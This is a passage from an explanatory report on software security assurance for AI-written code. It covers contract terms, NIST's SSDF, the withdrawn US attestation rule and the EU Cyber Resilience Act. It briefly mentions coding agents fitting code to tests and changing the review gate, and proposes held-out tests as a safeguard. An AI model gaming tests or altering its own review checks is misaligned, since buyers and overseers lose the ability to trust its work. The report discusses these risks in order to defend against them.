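Part 2 keeps the supplier's agents from fitting their code to the tests. It also lets the tester check only written requirements, so a rule such as a minimum password length has to be in the contract. The buyer pays for these tests, but a tool that generates them, such as AutoBaxBuilder, could make some of them affordable for a small buyer.

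Part 3 requires the kinds of records described in the previous section. In NIST's draft framework, Booth and colleagues suggest similar contract terms, including provenance data for all components, and a policy on what to archive for each release and for how long. Here the supplier must also keep the old test environment for two years, because part 4 can't be used without it.

Part 4 makes the records worth more than a declaration. The buyer can repeat all the automatic tests, but may have time for only a sample of the records that a person has to check, such as reviews and interviews. Suppose that there are 200 of these records and ten are false. If a tester picks 30 at random, the probability of missing all ten is

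*(170/200) × (169/199) × … × (161/191) ≈ 0.19,*

so the tester has an 81% chance of finding at least one. A supplier who doesn't want to show its code to the buyer can agree on an independent tester who keeps it confidential.

Part 5 resembles a team's internal procedure for exceptions, but the buyer approves the exceptions because an attack would harm the buyer's members.

### The SSDF and the US rule on attestations

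A contract can also refer to the SSDF, NIST's set of development practices, which private organisations use voluntarily unless a contract or a government rule requires it. The contract should name the version, because NIST says the draft of version 1.2 adds two practices to version 1.1, on continuous improvement and on reliable updates. For cloud services, Booth and colleagues advise an agreement that specifies which party performs each task and how each provider will attest to it.

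US federal agencies once had to obtain a self-attestation from the producer of certain outside software before using it, on a form written by CISA, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). The rule followed the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which attackers hid malicious code in updates to a widely used network-management product. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* explains that the government wanted a standard way to evaluate its software suppliers.

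The White House budget office withdrew that rule on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, the office's director, Vought (2026), called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and objected that it did not account for insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and write assurance policies that match their risks. They may keep using the form and may require a component list by contract. For a cloud platform, Vought says this list should cover the running system.

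No government-wide US rule now requires agencies to collect these attestations, but an individual agency can still demand one. Morrison Foerster expects this to increase uncertainty for sellers (*OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements*, 2026). A supplier to ten agencies could face ten sets of requirements instead of one form.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies whether or not a contract mentions security. It covers software and hardware products that connect to a device or network, including the remote services those products need to function. A booking website alone would probably fall outside the Act. If the supplier sold a booking app for phones, the Act could cover both the app and its server.

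Part I of the Act's Annex I (reproduced in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII*) sets requirements for the product. Depending on the manufacturer's risk assessment, the product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, have secure default settings and prevent unauthorised access. Part II covers the manufacturer's processes, such as keeping a component list, testing security regularly and repairing vulnerabilities. These requirements are about as general as those in the ASVS, so a manufacturer still has to turn them into rules for its own product.

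The manufacturer must also write technical documentation before the product goes on sale. According to Springlex's *Article 31 Technical documentation* (2024), the documentation must describe how the manufacturer ensures compliance, and the manufacturer must keep it up to date at least throughout the support period. That period is at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time. Annex VII lists the contents, including the risk assessment and reports of the tests that verified conformity.

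Who checks conformity depends on the product:

| Product | Example | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A booking app | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | A password manager | The manufacturer, if it applied a suitable recognised standard or certification scheme; otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | A firewall | An outside body |
| Critical | A smartcard | An outside body; the Commission can also make a European certificate compulsory |

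Mondaq's legal briefing *Countdown To Compliance* describes most of these rules. It presents certification of critical products as already compulsory, but the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, requires a certificate only after the European Commission adopts a further act.

The recognised standards are late. A product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform only once the EU's Official Journal has cited that standard. By 27 July 2026 the journal had cited none, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first European standard for the Act appeared on 18 November and that more than 30 others are in preparation. The first standard contains general principles, and detailed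 standards for products such as browsers and password managers will follow. If these aren't ready in time, more manufacturers of class I products will need an outside assessment.

The Act takes effect in stages, which Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* sets out:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | The rules for assessment bodies |
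| 11 September 2026 | The duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties, including the security requirements and technical documentation |

A manufacturer that learns of an attack on a vulnerability in its product must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. This duty already covers products sold before December 2027. The EU's reporting platform doesn't yet record when a manufacturer learned of the attack, so the manufacturer must be able to prove the time from its own records.

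The other duties apply to older products only after a "substantial modification", a change that affects compliance with Part I or alters the product's intended purpose. The manufacturer then has to assess conformity again. Teams whose agents merge many changes a day therefore need somebody to notice which changes are substantial.

Breaching the Act's main duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Giving authorities or assessment bodies misleading information in reply to a request can lead to fines of up to €5 million or 1% of turnover. Public buyers also gain some leverage, because EU countries must consider compliance with Annex I when they buy products covered by the Act.

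### AI-written code in laws and audit guidance

None of these rules sets a different standard for AI-written code. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer is whoever markets a product under its own name, including a company that had somebody else develop it. A company therefore can't pass responsibility to the agent or its vendor by showing that no employee wrote the faulty function. The White House memo doesn't mention AI. NIST's practices are meant for any type of software development, whatever the technology.

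Neither NIST's SP 800-218A nor the Cyber Resilience Act's article on high-risk AI systems covers an ordinary payroll program written by an AI agent, though both are easy to misread that way. SP 800-218A supplements the SSDF with guidance on developing generative AI models. The article covers products that are themselves high-risk AI systems.

The law treats AI-generated and human-written code alike, so nobody has to prove who wrote what. But it therefore doesn't require the precautions that matter most for agents, such as hiding some tests from them or keeping them from changing the review gate. Buyers who want those precautions have to put them in a contract.

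Voluntary audit guidance can help with the wording. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry group, published Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) in June. It covers applications that use AI models, whoever wrote their code, but much of it would suit AI-written code too:

| Control | What the guidance expects | How a buyer of AI-written code could use it |
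|---|---|---|
| A&A-02 | An independent assessment at least once a year | Ask whether the assessor examined agents' permissions and the review gate |
| AIS-04 | Samples of completed threat models, vulnerability tickets, change approvals and code reviews | Choose some changes by agents and ask who approved them |
| AIS-05 | A testing strategy with criteria for accepting new systems and versions | Check that the criteria include held-out security tests |

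The guidance tells auditors to ask for both the written policy and evidence that the process is in use. For example, an auditor of the booking service could pick a recent change to the cancellation page and ask for its threat model, test results and reviewer's name. No law requires suppliers to follow this guidance, so the pressure to follow it comes from customers who ask for it.

### Do such requirements improve security or produce paperwork?

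Supporters of required evidence argue that it makes suppliers test. Consider a supplier who cares only about money. Let c be the cost of proper testing, L the supplier's loss if a false statement comes to light, and p the probability that it does. Testing is the cheaper choice if

*p × L > c.*

If testing costs €20,000 and exposure would cost €200,000, the chance of exposure, p, has to exceed 10% for testing to be the cheaper choice. It may be lower than that if nobody reads the declaration, but it can easily be higher if the buyer has the right to repeat the tests and uses it. The argument is therefore much stronger for requiring evidence that somebody checks than for requiring signatures alone. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes, because no penalty prevents a false statement that the supplier believes.

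Critics reply that suppliers learn to produce documents instead of secure software. Vought wrote that the US rule "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". SC Media's opinion article *The Trump administration's recent OMB memo walks back important secure-by-design concepts* criticises the withdrawal and calls it odd that the memo still endorses the old form. It recommends CISA's guide for software buyers. Both sides favour judging suppliers by risk, but they disagree mainly about whether agencies will do so without a common minimum.

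Much of the cost of producing evidence is fixed, so the burden is heavier for small firms. If the evidence for one product costs €30,000, that is 10% of annual revenue for a firm with sales of €300,000, but 0.1% for one with €30 million. Even large companies find the rules hard to apply. *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* (Galvão, Coelho and Campos, 2026) describes how a large European manufacturer aligned itself with NIS2, an EU directive on the security of organisations in important sectors. It reports that companies struggle to choose among too many overlapping frameworks, often set out in very long documents.

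The EU has tried to limit the burden. In its July 2026 guidance, the European Commission gives 67 practical examples and pays particular attention to small firms, according to its announcement, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Organisations that support open-source projects without selling them, which the Cyber Resilience Act calls stewards, have lighter duties. From December 2027 they must have a documented security policy and cooperate with the authorities, according to Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act*. A company that sells open-source software commercially can have the full duties of a manufacturer.

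Volunteer maintainers may still be affected, because manufacturers must exercise due diligence on the third-party components in their products, and the easiest way to do that is to send the maintainers a questionnaire. It would be fairer for the manufacturer to test the component and share the results with the project.

Software can also reduce the work. *CYBERFORT* (2026) describes an open-source platform, used by 43 organisations, that links scan results to the Act's requirements. A firm can count one piece of evidence towards several laws and standards instead of collecting it again for each, though linking scan results to legal requirements doesn't make the scans more thorough.

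AI can also write the arguments. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and Marijan, 2026) describes an AI agent that searched the documents of a wildfire-monitoring system and wrote 70 assurance cases for the Cyber Resilience Act. The cases cited an average of about 4.4 documents or other items each. Such an agent could save a small firm weeks of work, but it could also make the critics' problem worse. A supplier can now produce a convincing file at almost no cost, and the number of items cited doesn't show whether they support the claim. An assessor who receives such files has more reason to repeat some of the tests.

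No one has measured whether attestation or certification has reduced vulnerabilities. Vought's word "unproven" is therefore fair, but the memo cites no evidence that the rule failed. The standard process ran across the US government only from 2024 to January 2026, which left little time to observe an effect. The Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements don't apply yet.

A study of whether requiring evidence makes products more secure would run the same held-out attacks on similar products from suppliers who had to provide evidence and from suppliers who did not. This would be better than counting published vulnerabilities, because a supplier who starts testing properly will find and report more of them. The study would also have to separate suppliers who only signed a declaration from those whose tests somebody repeated, since the two requirements give suppliers very different reasons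 to test.
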